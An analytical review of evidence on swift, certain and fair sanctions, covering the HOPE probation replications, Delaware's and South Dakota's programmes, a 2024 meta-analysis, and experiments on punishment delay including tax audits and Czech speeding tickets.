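All three differences were significant overall, but by 24 months the difference was significant only in Tarrant County. The 24-month figures cover only 625 people. Most of the extra cost came from residential treatment and incarceration. In Hawaii, the expected savings came from keeping people out of prison for years. In at least two of the new sites, a revocation could lead to at most about 90 days in prison, so each revocation that HOPE prevented would have saved much less.

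### The dispute over drug use

Officers tested HOPE probationers at random and far more often, so official drug tests aren't a fair comparison of drug use between the groups. The evaluators therefore gave some people in both groups the same test, an oral swab, at their follow-up interviews. At 12 months they had results for 72 HOPE probationers and 77 people on ordinary probation. According to CrimeSolutions, the HOPE group was significantly less likely to test positive.

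In *Still HOPEful*, Humphreys and Kilmer (2020) argue that this result changes the trial's conclusion. The evaluators had pre-registered drug use as an outcome, which means they publicly committed to measuring it before they knew the results. Pre-registration is meant to stop researchers from reporting only the outcomes that suit them. Humphreys and Kilmer point out that the trial's main article, published in 2016, reported the largely negative registered outcomes but left out the one on drug use, which had significantly improved.

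This is a fair complaint about the article. Drug use was HOPE's main target, and in Hawaii most of the long-term reduction in charges was in drug charges. The final report's plan lists missed appointments, positive drug tests and re-arrests as the three primary outcomes, and HOPE did better on two of them. The complaint applies less to the final report, which came out two years before Humphreys and Kilmer's reply and credits HOPE with reducing drug use. When CrimeSolutions reviewed the trial again in 2021, it considered the drug tests but kept its low rating because the programme had not reduced crime and had increased violations.

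The swab result is less reliable than the rest of the trial. The 149 people tested were about a tenth of those randomized, and they had to be living in the community at the time and agree to an interview and a swab. HOPE sent more people to jail and residential treatment. If its heaviest drug users were more often away, the people left to test would have shown less drug use even if nobody's behaviour had changed. The evaluators found no sign that the people they interviewed differed from those they missed, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out this problem. HOPE probably reduced drug use, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

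Humphreys and Kilmer also argue that differences among the sites suggest some outcomes depended on how well each site carried out the programme. The table below lists the fastest county first. Each pair of percentages gives the HOPE group's figure, then the control group's.

| County | Hearing within 3 days | New arrest | Probation revoked | New conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarrant | 66% | 37% / 41% | 35% / 41% | 16% / 19% |
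| Essex | 56% | 43% / 48% | 19% / 23% | 23% / 24% |
| Saline | 38% | 38% / 44% | 33% / 13% | 39% / 22% |
| Clackamas | 37% | 43% / 45% | 17% / 9% | 35% / 39% |

The revocation figures fit the argument well. HOPE probationers had slightly fewer revocations in the two faster counties and significantly more in the two slower ones. In Tarrant, HOPE probationers also went about 50% longer before a first revocation, and 9% had a new drug arrest, compared with 17% of the control group.

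But the two faster counties also had the highest revocation rates under ordinary probation. Where ordinary officers revoked probation for only 9% or 13% of people, HOPE had little room to lower the rate, and its extra testing could easily raise it. So either speed or the ordinary revocation rate could explain the pattern. Tarrant also did better than the other sites on most other parts of the programme, including certainty, so even if good implementation had a real effect, that would not show that speed was responsible.

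Differences in new arrests between the HOPE and comparison groups don't closely follow the counties' speed. The largest difference in the share of people with a new arrest was in Saline, one of the slow counties. HOPE probationers averaged significantly fewer arrests each in two counties, Saline (0.67 against 0.99) and Tarrant, a fast county (0.48 against 0.68). Slightly more HOPE probationers in Saline had a new conviction than had a new arrest. Some of the convictions may have been for older offences, or the arrest records may be incomplete. The evaluators repeatedly asked for the FBI's national records but never got them. Four counties are too few to read much into any of these patterns.

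### Why the results differed from Hawaii's

HOPE probationers had more violations because they were monitored more closely. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) notes that a programme that watches people more closely will catch them more often. Officers gave the HOPE group 26,991 drug tests and the control group 4,942. The HOPE group had 2,107 drug-related violations and the control group 915, or about 8 per 100 tests under HOPE and 19 under ordinary probation. Ordinary officers may have tested mainly people they suspected, so this difference could exaggerate the improvement. Non-drug violations are more informative because drug tests don't reveal them. The HOPE group had 1,663 and the control group 2,219, which is about a quarter fewer per person under HOPE.

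So the higher number of violations is not good evidence that people on HOPE behaved worse. Closer monitoring probably also explains some of the extra revocations in Saline and Clackamas. It explains much less of the difference from Hawaii, where HOPE also tested people several times as often and still halved revocations. It also doesn't explain why new arrests barely fell, since a new arrest doesn't usually depend on a drug test.

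Lattimore and colleagues put more emphasis on the ordinary probation that HOPE was compared with. In one of the new sites, unlike in Honolulu, ordinary probation officers could jail people briefly on their own authority, and they did so in the control group. Across all the sites, more than half of the control group went to jail at some point. At least two sites also based ordinary probation partly on "risk-needs-responsivity", an approach that matches supervision and treatment to each person's risk of reoffending and the problems behind it. Many criminologists regard this approach as best practice.

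The interviews support this explanation. People in both groups strongly believed that their probation officer would find out about a violation and have them arrested. After a year, HOPE probationers were more certain than the others that the judge would respond, but the difference was much smaller than the one Alm described in Honolulu, where people had learned to ignore warnings. If speed deters mainly by convincing people that punishment is certain, it can't add much where they already believe that.

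In separate interviews with 21 HOPE probationers, most said they gave little thought to punishment before a violation, although some became more careful over time. This looks more like what Nagin and Pogarsky call poor impulse control than like discounting, so quicker hearings might do little for these people. We have no comparable evidence from Honolulu, so it's unclear whether probationers there were different.

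Ordinary probation at the new sites may not have been as good as this suggests. HOPE staff in three of the counties described it as erratic, much as Alm had described Honolulu's, but they were enthusiastic about HOPE and may have exaggerated. Even if they did, Tarrant is a problem for the explanation. Ordinary officers there revoked probation for 41% of people, which left plenty of room for improvement, yet HOPE's rate of 35% was not significantly lower.

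The participants were also lower risk than those in Hawaii. They had an average of seven earlier arrests instead of 16 or 17, and only 55% of them counted as high risk. HOPE can't do much for people who would have complied anyway, and it may harm them if the extra tests turn a minor lapse into a jail stay that costs them a job. (Some probationers at the new sites did lose jobs because they had to leave work for drug tests.)

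Saline fits this explanation. Its records put only 24% of its HOPE probationers at moderate or high risk, and HOPE more than doubled revocations there. Those records may be out of date, because the county admitted people after new violations and may not have reassessed them. Essex fits the explanation badly, because participants there averaged 13 earlier arrests, not far below the figure in Hawaii, yet HOPE reduced the share with a new arrest by only five percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Across the whole control group, 44% had a new arrest, so HOPE had plenty of room to reduce crime.

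Weak delivery could explain poor results in Clackamas. The district attorney had brought HOPE there without much consultation, and many probation officers thought it got in the way of more useful work. They worked for the sheriff, so the HOPE judge had no authority over them. Tarrant had none of these problems. It had already run a similar programme for about a year, its judge was clearly in charge, and its hearings were nearly as prompt as Honolulu's. If delivery were the main reason the replication fell short of Hawaii's results, Tarrant should have had results like Hawaii's. Instead, the share of people with a new arrest was four percentage points lower under HOPE, with a rough confidence interval from 14 points lower to six points higher.

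All the sites also had grants, coaching from Hawken's team and outside monitoring. A county that adopts HOPE by itself would probably have less help than any of them. If a programme needs even better conditions than these to work, that is a serious practical objection to it.

Alm makes a different objection, that the sites copied only part of his programme. He told the evaluators in late 2017 that HOPE's sanctions were supposed to support a probation service that already used risk-needs-responsivity and motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. Lattimore and colleagues reply that neither the government's call for applications nor the original Hawaii evaluation described HOPE this way. They did not measure how much the sites used either approach, so the trial can't rule out that the full combination works better. But at least two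 of the sites used risk-needs-responsivity to some extent, and HOPE did not significantly reduce the share of people with a new arrest at any of the four.

Alm may have made the difference in Hawaii. He believed in the programme and could persuade police, jailers and defence lawyers to cooperate. The new judges had his script for the warning hearing, and in three counties they followed it closely, but they couldn't get his standing with the other agencies from a script. This explanation is hard to test with four sites. The best evidence against it still comes from Honolulu, where Hawken and Kleiman found similar results among probationers assigned to other judges. But those judges worked in a court system that Alm had already changed, so their results show only that HOPE did not depend on which judge held the hearing.

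The last possibility is that the first result from Hawaii overstated the effect. The difference in arrests was nearly six times its standard error, so it was not a fluke of random assignment. But it came from one city, over one year, in a study by people who already favoured the idea. Governments also tend to pay for replications of programmes with striking first results, and later results are usually weaker. After 76 months, the share of people in the Hawaii trial with a new charge was only five percentage points lower under HOPE. The four-site trial found a difference of four points in new arrests. These figures are similar, though they measure different things over different periods. Hawaii's 26-point reduction in the first year stands out, and better ordinary probation and lower-risk participants at the new sites seem to account for only part of the difference.

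## Other swift-sanction programmes and the pooled result

Several American states have tried HOPE's principles in other forms. Delaware tested them in a randomized trial and found no benefit. South Dakota's programme for repeat drunk drivers has much better results, but judges chose who took part. A 2024 meta-analysis of the available evaluations found a small average effect on reoffending.

### Delaware's "Decide Your Time"

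O'Connell, Brent and Visher (2016), in *Decide Your Time*, randomly assigned half of 400 high-risk probationers to standard probation and half to a programme of drug tests and fixed sanctions. According to CrimeSolutions, everyone eligible had failed an initial drug test. The study tested whether HOPE's principles would work on chronic drug users, but the programme wasn't a copy of HOPE.

Probationers had two weeks to prepare a plan for staying sober. They then had to phone in every day, as on HOPE, and give a urine sample on random days, about once a week. Each failed test or missed appointment brought a heavier sanction.

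| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| First | Four days in a probation violation centre, then Saturday treatment sessions and two scheduled tests a week |
| Second | A 6 pm curfew as well |
| Third | Five days in the centre, then back to the curfew |
| Fourth | Removal from the programme and a hearing before a judge |

People returned to weekly tests after thirty days without a failure, and moved to lighter supervision after three clean months on weekly tests. The judge became involved only at the end, so the earlier sanctions apparently didn't have to wait for a court date.

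After 18 months the two groups did not differ significantly in arrests, drug use or successful completion of probation. A trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit, but it would very probably have detected an effect like the 26-point drop in Honolulu. If about half of each group was arrested, the 95% confidence interval would extend roughly ten percentage points either side of the estimated difference.

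Two of the explanations for the four-site trial's result don't fit well here. The participants were high risk, and an on-site evaluator continually checked the officers' records to make sure they followed the manual. A third explanation, that ordinary probation was already fairly good, may still apply, because some of those eligible were on a level of probation that already required weekly contact with an officer.

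Results on some measures differed by probationers' age, employment and participation in treatment, whichever group they were in. O'Connell and colleagues conclude that swift, certain and fair supervision is not a "one-size-fits-all" strategy and that programmes should pay more attention to employment and treatment. That advice may be right, but the trial did not assign jobs or treatment at random, and people who attend treatment may already be more determined to change.

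### South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety programme

South Dakota's attorney general, Larry Long, started 24/7 Sobriety in five counties in 2005. Courts often ordered drunk drivers to stop drinking, but hardly anyone enforced the order. Under Long's programme, people arrested again for drunk driving had to take a breath test every morning and evening as a condition of bail. Anyone who tested positive went straight to jail, usually for a day or two. Those who missed a test faced arrest and the same short stay.

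The programme later took in other offences and began to use ankle bracelets that test for alcohol every half hour. Kilmer and Midgette (2017), in *Using Certainty and Celerity to Deter Crime*, report that more than 30,000 people had taken part by February 2017, in a state with about 650,000 adults. Participants took and passed over 99% of the scheduled breath tests, although 47% of participants failed or missed at least one. (Some of those who passed had been drinking. Someone who passes a test at 8 am can have a few drinks and still pass in the evening.)

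To estimate the effect on crime, Kilmer and Midgette used the records of 20,243 people arrested for a second or third drunk-driving offence. Judges and probation officers decided who took part, so a simple comparison of participants with everyone else could have been biased. In counties with the programme, 28% of eligible people entered it in 2006 and 39% in 2011. A judge might have picked the worst cases because they needed it most, or the most promising because they were likely to succeed. Some people also joined to get a restricted driving licence.

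The researchers therefore used the programme's gradual spread from county to county to estimate its effect, a method known as instrumental variables. Suppose a third of eligible people enter the programme once their county has it, and the rearrest rate among all eligible people then falls by four percentage points. If the programme affects only those who enter it, it must have lowered their rearrest rate by about 12 points. Kilmer and Midgette's model was more elaborate, but the idea is the same. The method works only if nothing else that affects reoffending changed when a county adopted the programme.

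In *Criminal Deterrence*, the published version of the study, Kilmer and Midgette (2020) estimate that participation cut the chance of rearrest or probation revocation within a year by 13.7 percentage points, or 49%. The table lists this estimate with those for longer follow-up periods from the 2017 draft. The last two columns are derived by dividing the percentage-point reduction by the percentage reduction.

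| Time since arrest | Reduction in points | Reduction in per cent | Implied rate without 24/7 | Implied rate with 24/7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13.7 | 49% | 28% | 14% |
| 24 months | 13.8 | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| 36 months | 11.7 | 26% | 45% | 33% |

The draft presents all three estimates as solid, but the published version says the precision of the later two depends on the details of the model. If those two are about right, the gap opened in the first year and then stopped growing. The median participant on breath tests spent only 109 days in the programme, so most of the benefit probably came during testing or soon afterwards. But participants' arrests did not catch up later, which would have happened if the tests had only postponed them.

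These numbers may partly reflect which counties took part. Long chose the first five largely through personal relationships with their judges and sheriffs, who may have been unusually energetic in other ways too. The study also counts a county as having the programme only once enrolment reaches a quarter of its usual monthly drunk-driving arrests, so the measure partly reflects how keen local officials were. The state was also running more sobriety checkpoints and media campaigns in the same period. It is somewhat reassuring that Kilmer and Midgette found no visible difference in repeat drunk-driving arrests between the pilot counties and the rest before 2005.

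In an earlier county-level study by Kilmer and others, repeat drunk-driving arrests fell by 12% and domestic violence arrests by 9% after a county adopted the programme. First-time drunk-driving arrests, which the programme should hardly affect, did not change. The total number of traffic crashes did not fall. CrimeSolutions notes that the researchers adjusted for differences in policing, alcohol outlets, snowfall and the Sturgis motorcycle rally.

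A third study with a similar design is harder to believe. It linked the programme to a 4% drop in adult deaths from all causes. If about one adult in a hundred dies each year, that would be around 260 fewer deaths a year statewide. The programme took in roughly 2,500 new people a year, so it would have to prevent about one death for every ten people who entered. A few months of breath tests can't plausibly do that. Either the estimate is too high by chance, or something else was improving in the counties that adopted the programme. If something else was improving, the arrest figures could also overstate the programme's effect.

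Montana copied the programme, and Midgette and Kilmer (2021), in *Can novel 'swift-certain-fair' programs work outside of pioneering jurisdictions?*, evaluated it with the same method. They studied 2,768 people convicted of a second drunk-driving offence, 356 of whom took part. Using their preferred model, they estimated that the programme reduced drunk-driving rearrests within a year by 86%. This very large estimate is fragile. Only nine participants (2.5%) were rearrested, criminal histories were missing for a large part of the sample, and the result would not be statistically significant under a stricter test that Midgette and Kilmer describe. An earlier report on the Montana data, *Effect of Montana 24/7 Sobriety Program on DUI Re-arrest* (2020), suggested a reduction of perhaps 45% to 70% and said the missing histories ruled out stronger claims about causation. The programme may well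 have worked in Montana, but the 86% estimate is too uncertain to plan around.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

*Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs* (Pattavina and colleagues, 2024) combined 24 separate evaluations from 18 studies. The average effect on reoffending was −0.058, where a negative number means less reoffending in the programmes. The effect was statistically significant, but even a very small effect can be significant when the pool includes enough people.

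Researchers express effects like this on more than one scale. In the four-site trial, 44 of every 100 probationers under ordinary supervision were arrested. If −0.058 is a correlation, a swift-sanction programme would lower that number to about 38. If it is a difference in standard deviations, the number would fall to about 42. Either way, at least nine in ten probationers would have the same arrest outcome as under ordinary supervision. The four-site trial's own difference of four points, which was not significant by itself, is midway between these two estimates.

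Pattavina and colleagues also looked for moderators, features of a study or programme that go with larger or smaller effects, and found weak ones or none. This does not show that speed makes no difference, because testing speed would require the actual time from violation to sanction in each programme, and few places record it. South Dakota, for example, tells its counties to jail violators immediately but has no systematic data on what they do. A moderator for swiftness would therefore mostly compare programmes' promises, which vary little because nearly all promised to be swift.

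The researchers conclude that the evidence is too weak to justify continued government funding of these programmes in their current form as a way of reducing reoffending. They suggest the programmes may rest on a "flawed theory of recidivism", because threats do nothing about the reasons people offend, such as addiction or the company they keep. They think adding treatment might help, but say nobody has yet shown that it does. They see more promise in approaches that build a relationship between officer and probationer.

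A small average effect doesn't show which part of the theory is wrong. Swift sanctions might deter people but add little where ordinary probation already deters them. They might also reduce drug use without affecting other crime much. An older pooled estimate fits the second explanation. WSIPP's *"Swift, certain, and fair" supervision* (2023), from the Washington State legislature's research institute, covers studies up to January 2017. It puts the effect on crime at −0.105, just short of statistical significance, compared with −0.257 for violations of supervision rules and −0.445 for illicit drug use. The drug figure comes from only two results, so its size is very uncertain, but we would expect this order if people mostly stop doing what officers check for.

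Whether to fund these programmes also depends on what they cost. WSIPP estimates that swift-sanction supervision in Washington costs about $80 less per person than the alternative, with a 65% chance that its benefits exceed its costs. At that price, a small effect is worth having. In the four-site trial, HOPE cost over $3,000 more per person after two years, which would be much harder to justify for a small effect.

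### What the defenders say

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the meta-analysis, and no major new trial seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The model's defenders made their case before the meta-analysis, in reply to earlier critics and to the 2016 trials. In *Academics Defend HOPE Probation*, Kleiman, Kilmer and Fisher (2014) argued that these programmes improve on ordinary practice by replacing severity with speed and certainty and making sanctions more predictable.

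In *Swift–Certain–Fair* (2016), Kleiman conceded that the Delaware programme "must largely be judged a failure" and called the four-site results mixed. But he also listed programmes he considered successful, including 24/7 Sobriety, a pilot with parolees in Seattle and a statewide programme in Washington. Alm gave a similar list in *HOPE Probation* (2016), adding programmes in Kentucky and Michigan.

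The Washington programme is the largest of these. Portland State University's *A Supervision Policy with Scope* describes an evaluation that compared nearly 5,000 participants with more than 15,000 people supervised before the change, matched on background and risk. Participants had lower rates of felony and violent reoffending and were 20% less likely to be locked up for violations. The confinement result is weak evidence about behaviour, since the policy was meant to reduce confinement. The drop in reoffending is more informative, but the two groups were supervised in different years, and matching can't correct for other changes in the state over that time.

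In Civil Beat's *Honolulu Prosecutor's Tenacious Push for a Different Kind of Probation Has Failed* (2024), Alm still blames poor copying, comparing the unsuccessful sites to people in Nebraska who set up a hula school after watching hula on television. This may be fair to many of the copies. A 2015 survey of 28 states with HOPE or a similar programme found that they had adopted an average of 10 of its 14 elements. Three-quarters held swift hearings, but only 13% applied consistent sanctions. Alm's criticism doesn't fit the four-site trial, however, because he sometimes visited those sites himself.

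Alm has not persuaded Hawaii's courts either. According to Civil Beat, the state largely stopped using HOPE during the Covid-19 pandemic, and in 2023 the judiciary strongly opposed a bill to bring it back statewide. Its representatives said they believed in swift consequences but objected to fixed jail terms, which they thought too lenient for some high-risk offenders and needlessly harsh for others. Alm, now Honolulu's prosecutor, thinks the judiciary relies too much on results from the mainland.

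### One easily detected behaviour

Perhaps swift sanctions work best when a programme has a single rule that is easy to check. Critics of HOPE suggested early on that it might suit only people whose offending comes from drugs or alcohol. 24/7 Sobriety is close to the ideal case. A breath test gives its result on the spot, and drinking is part of the offence the programme is meant to prevent, whereas someone who stops taking drugs can still steal.

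Delaware's programme counts against the simplest version of this idea, because it also concentrated on one behaviour that a test can detect and did not reduce even that behaviour. Frequency of testing might explain the difference. If a drug stays detectable in urine for three days, one random test a week catches a single use only about 40% of the time, and HOPE's six tests a month would catch it about half the time. A heavy drinker who has to take a breath test every morning has very little chance of avoiding detection.

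That explanation is about certainty. Punishment also comes sooner, since a person who drinks at night may be in jail by breakfast, while a HOPE probationer might take drugs a week before going to jail. But even at the steep discount factor of 0.9 a month, a week's delay reduces a penalty's weight by only about 2%. If the shorter wait matters here, it must be because people about to drink are far more impatient than that, or because they connect a punishment with the act more easily when it comes the next morning.

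Montana's looser programme offers a rough comparison with South Dakota's. According to Midgette and colleagues, evidence of drinking always counts as a violation in South Dakota but may not in Montana. Montana's officers also don't go looking for people who miss a test. Participants in Montana missed about 4% of their breath tests, about 15 times as many as they failed, and 82% had at least one violation, compared with fewer than half in South Dakota. The looser rules may have encouraged people to skip tests, but the states differ in too many other ways to be sure.

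A more basic difficulty is that the alcohol programmes and the drug programmes had different kinds of evaluation.

| Programme | Target | Usual testing | Random assignment | Change in reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOPE, Honolulu | Drugs | Six a month at first | Yes | Large drop in arrests in the first year |
| HOPE, four sites | Drugs | Frequent and random | Yes | No significant drop in the share arrested |
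| Decide Your Time, Delaware | Drugs | One a week at first | Yes | No significant difference |
| 24/7, South Dakota | Alcohol | Two a day | No | About half as many people rearrested or revoked in a year |
| 24/7, Montana | Alcohol | Two a day | No | Large but uncertain drop in drunk-driving arrests |

Alcohol programmes may do better because drinking is easier to police, or they may only look better because these studies did not assign drinkers at random. Kilmer and Midgette also worked on both individual-level alcohol studies, and Kilmer had publicly defended the model beforehand. The single-behaviour idea is plausible and has some support from the results on drug use and rule violations. A trial that randomly assigned repeat drunk drivers to twice-daily testing would test it much better, particularly if the trial also varied how soon the jail stay began.

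## Studies that vary only the delay

Researchers have delayed penalties smaller than jail, including shocks for rats, fines for cheating at cards, tax penalties and speeding tickets. They have also studied court systems that became faster or slower. No court seems to have randomly assigned offenders to start the same jail stay early or late. A delay of a few seconds weakens a punishment in animals, but delays of days or weeks mostly have small effects in people. In two tax experiments, people were more honest when they had to wait.

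### Punishment after a few seconds

In *The Delay-of-Punishment Gradient* (1959), the psychologist Leon Kamin gave rats electric shocks for a response they had already learned, and varied the number of seconds between the response and the shock. The longer the delay, the less the shock suppressed the response. Solomon, Turner and Lessac (1968) found a similar pattern in dogs. They punished puppies for eating a forbidden food, some at once and others several seconds later, and then left each puppy alone with the food. The puppies punished at once resisted it longest.

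Dušek and Traxler (2024) write in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* that early research on child development also stressed punishing very soon after the misbehaviour. They add that the criminologists Pratt and Turanovic question the practical relevance of such studies because the studies typically measure delay in seconds.

The doubt seems right. A three-day wait is quick by HOPE's standards but thousands of times longer than the delays in the animal experiments. If people stopped connecting an act with its punishment as quickly as rats do, jail after three days would teach them no more than jail after three months.

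A rat relies almost entirely on timing to learn which act brought the shock, so the animal experiments are good evidence that learning by association needs close timing when nobody can explain the punishment. They provide little evidence about sanctions that come weeks later, because a court can explain what a punishment is for.

### Drink-driving scenarios

The easiest way to vary only the delay in studies of people is to describe an offence, change how soon the penalty would come, and ask readers how likely they would be to commit the offence. The rest of the description stays the same, so certainty and severity can't explain a difference in the answers. Nagin and Pogarsky used drink-driving scenarios with students in a 2001 study.

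Later papers summarise the results of the 2001 study differently. *Classical deterrence theory revisited* (Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues) cites it as evidence that celerity influences potential offenders. *Court Delays and Criminal Recidivism* (Andersen, 2023) cites it for the view that celerity seems to be the least important of the three properties of punishment. Both could be right if celerity has a small effect, and neither suggests that it matters more than certainty.

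Scenarios also have a weakness, which is that they make respondents think about the future penalty. People with what Nagin and Pogarsky (2004) call poor impulse control may never think about it when they are outside a bar at midnight. We can therefore learn something about discounting from scenarios, but they probably don't capture how these people behave.

### Cheating at cards

In an experiment by Buckenmaier and colleagues, 296 people at a Harvard laboratory played 28 rounds of a game in which they guessed which of 32 cards the computer had drawn. A correct guess earned 10 units (worth a dollar) and a wrong one earned 4, so an honest player could expect about 4.2 units a round. In four of the rounds, players could cheat by looking at the card before guessing. Cheating could also reduce a donation to charity, a rule the researchers added to make cheating feel wrong.

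Each act of cheating had a 25% chance of detection. A player who was caught lost 10 units and sat out a round, losing another 4.2 units on average. Even with these penalties, cheating gained a player about 6.5 units on average. The researchers varied when players learned whether they had been caught and how much later the punishment came.

| Players learned the outcome | Punishment came | Share of opportunities taken to cheat |
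|---|---|---|
| In the same round | 1 round after cheating | 38.2% |
| In the same round | 3 rounds after cheating | 53.2% |
| 2 rounds later | 3 rounds after cheating | 50.4% |
| 2 rounds later | 5 rounds after cheating | 37.5% |

Cheating rose when the delay before punishment increased from one round to three, as discounting predicts, but fell when the delay increased to five. We would expect this pattern if a moderate delay makes punishment easiest to bear. Neither simple discounting nor simple dread predicts it, because under either one, deterrence would only weaken or only strengthen as the delay grows.

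Learning the outcome sooner seems to have made little difference by itself. Among players punished three rounds after cheating, those who learned the outcome at once cheated about as often as those who learned it two rounds later. This is only weak evidence against the idea that speed deters by making punishment seem more certain, because the researchers had told everyone that the chance of detection was 25%. A probationer, who has to guess the odds from experience, could infer much more from a prompt response than these players could.

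The experiment isolates delay well, but the delays were very short. A session lasted about 45 minutes, so two rounds took a few minutes at most. The researchers paid everyone at the end, so a late fine did not let a player keep the money any longer. Only the missed round and the one-minute wait that came with it actually happened later. Ordinary discounting over a few minutes should be close to zero, so it can't plausibly explain a jump of 15 percentage points.

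The statistical evidence is also moderate. In simple comparisons, the p-value is 0.03 for the difference between 53.2% and 38.2%, and 0.02 for the difference between 53.2% and 37.5%. Four groups allow six comparisons, and a strict correction for all six would require a p-value below about 0.008. The results are somewhat stronger in regressions that adjust for sex, age and earlier choices, but an unexpected pattern like this one needs replication before anyone uses it to design courts.

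The players' later choices fit poorly with the idea that prompt punishment teaches people not to cheat. Among players who had cheated before, those punished at the last opportunity were more likely to cheat at the next one than those who had got away with it. Buckenmaier and colleagues think the punished players were trying to win back their losses.

### Waiting for a tax audit

Tax authorities often take years to audit a return, but most tax experiments tell people at once whether they face an audit. Muehlbacher, Mittone and colleagues (2012), in *Uncertainty resolution in tax experiments*, tested whether the wait matters. At the University of Trento in Italy, 52 students each earned €20 by solving crossword puzzles and owed €6 in tax. They put the amount they chose to pay in an envelope, knowing there was a one-in-six chance that it would be audited. Anyone caught underpaying had to pay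 the missing tax plus a fine of twice that amount.

For 25 of the students, an experimenter threw a die to decide on the audit as soon as they handed over the envelope. The other 27 had to come back three weeks later for the throw. Everyone had to return after three weeks, even those who had already had their result, so the extra trip can't explain a difference between the groups. (The students left their student record books as a deposit to make sure they came.)

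Of the students with an immediate audit decision, 28% paid in full, compared with 59% of those who had to wait. Among those who evaded, the median payment was €4 in the delayed group and €0 in the immediate group. The difference in full payment was statistically significant, but the sample was so small that a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 57 percentage points.

Muehlbacher and colleagues conclude that the dread of waiting outweighed the discounting of the fine. That discounting would be small, since at the average discount rate for Italian offenders, a penalty loses less than 2% of its weight in three weeks. But the dread would have to be quite large. Evading the whole €6 was worth €3 on average, because an evader had five chances in six of keeping the €6 and one in six of ending up €12 worse off than an honest taxpayer. A student who cared only about the average payout and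 the wait would pay in full only if avoiding three weeks of uncertainty was worth more than €3 to them.

Another explanation is that the researchers announced the exact date of the audit decision, which may have made the audit more prominent to the students than it would be in real life. Muehlbacher and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against basing tax policy on the result before others replicate it, particularly outside Italy.

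Kogler, Mittone and Kirchler (2016), in *Delayed feedback on tax audits affects compliance and fairness perceptions*, repeated it in Vienna in a different form. Each of 126 students filed taxes in 22 rounds, with an audit chance of about 15%. One group heard after every round whether an audit had taken place. The other heard only at the end of the session, which lasted about half an hour. The researchers scheduled everyone's audits for rounds 3, 12 and 21.

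Students who had to wait for audit news paid 69% of the tax they owed, compared with 51% for those who heard at once. The gap was small at first and grew because the students with immediate news paid less and less. Learning predicts that pattern, while dread of the wait doesn't obviously do so. In 19 of the 22 rounds, the students with immediate news learned that no audit had happened. Kogler and colleagues point to research showing that people give too much weight to a rare event when they read its probability, and too little when they learn about it from experience. The waiting group knew only the stated 15% audit probability. In a questionnaire afterwards, they rated the probability of detection at 4.2 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.2 for the immediate group.

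Earlier tax experiments also found that compliance drops immediately after an audit, either because people think a second audit so soon is unlikely or because they want to recover the fine. The punished card players behaved similarly. This drop doesn't explain most of the Vienna result, because the gap between the groups was still about 16 points when Kogler and colleagues excluded the rounds just after audits.

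The evidence about waiting from the card game is less clear. In the version closest to the tax experiments, players heard the outcome two rounds late and paid the penalty straight afterwards. They cheated more than players who heard the outcome and paid the penalty immediately, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. So the evidence that waiting deters people comes mainly from two small tax experiments, and learning rather than dread may explain the result of one of them.

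The Vienna students who waited also considered the tax authority less fair. Kogler and colleagues suggest that this could reduce honesty in the long run, since other research links tax compliance to trust in the authorities. Their half-hour session was too short to test for a long-run effect.

### Speeding tickets

The best field evidence comes from Říčany, a town near Prague, where cameras measure the average speed of every passing car, so Dušek and Traxler could follow individual cars before and after a ticket. Most fines were about $40, and the amount did not rise with repeated offences. Drivers see no flash, so they usually learn that they have been caught when the ticket arrives. Delaying the ticket therefore delays both the news and the fine without changing the amount.

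The delays varied for two reasons. When the system started in 2014, the national police approved the cameras one at a time and the office then fell behind, so some drivers got a ticket within days and others waited three months. Later, the researchers persuaded the office to process each day's offences in random order, so some tickets went out within four days and most of the others after two to four weeks. The first period covered about 14,250 tickets and the second about 11,250.

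The random period is the stronger test of small delays. The backlog covers longer delays but needs more assumptions, partly because some cameras had longer backlogs than others and drivers on one road may differ from drivers on another. Dušek and Traxler compared drivers caught by the same camera in the same part of the year. After that adjustment, drivers with early and late tickets looked alike on the characteristics the researchers could check.

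Receiving a ticket reduced the likelihood of speeding by 34% to 44%, and the effect lasted. The size of the effect did not depend noticeably on when the ticket arrived. Tickets that took one, two or three months worked as well as those sent within four weeks, and tickets sent within four days worked no better than slower ones. The comparison is fairly precise because it covers about 540,000 trips in the backlog period and 308,000 in the random period.

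This result surprised the crime researchers whom Dušek and Traxler surveyed, who had predicted that swift tickets would reduce speeding more and late ones less. Of these researchers, 48% thought the speed of punishment played a major role in deterrence, although more than half of respondents said they knew of no evidence or that the evidence was scarce.

Dušek and Traxler's model helps to explain why the drivers didn't respond to the delay. Suppose a driver expects a ticket to arrive either one period after an offence, with probability $q$, or two periods after. The driver then multiplies the expected fine by

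$$\beta\delta\,[\,q+(1-q)\,\delta\,].$$

Here $\delta$ is the discount factor for one period, and $\beta$, which is at most one, represents present bias, an extra preference for what happens now. A driver who gets a late ticket may learn that tickets are slow, which lowers $q$. But even if $q$ falls from one to zero, the weight of the fine is only multiplied by $\delta$. With one-month periods and the Italian offenders' discount rate, this reduces the weight by about 2.5%.

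Present bias doesn't change this, because $\beta$ reduces the weight of next week's ticket and next month's equally. The same reasoning applies to HOPE. If people care far more about today than about any later day, an on-the-spot penalty deters them much more than any later one, but a three-day wait has little advantage over a three-month one.

Delay did affect whether drivers paid on time. When a ticket took a month or more, the share who paid within the 15-day deadline fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, from roughly 75%. Tickets sent within a day or two may have raised that share slightly. The experts predicted these effects quite accurately.

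Dušek and Traxler think that a prompt ticket makes the authority look well organised, so drivers expect it to pursue an unpaid fine. Even a late ticket shows drivers that the cameras work. They learn much less from the ticket itself about what happens to people who don't pay, so its timing is a useful clue. Other possible explanations are that drivers forget the trip, resent a bill that took three months to arrive, or know that the office has only a year to collect.

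Even where speed doesn't make a punishment stronger, it makes the effect start earlier. Suppose a driver would speed on ten trips during a three-month wait for a ticket, and a ticket cuts speeding by 40%. An immediate ticket would prevent four of those ten. A court that punishes sooner gets the same benefit if its punishments reduce offending at all. This argument for speed doesn't depend on any theory about impatience or memory.

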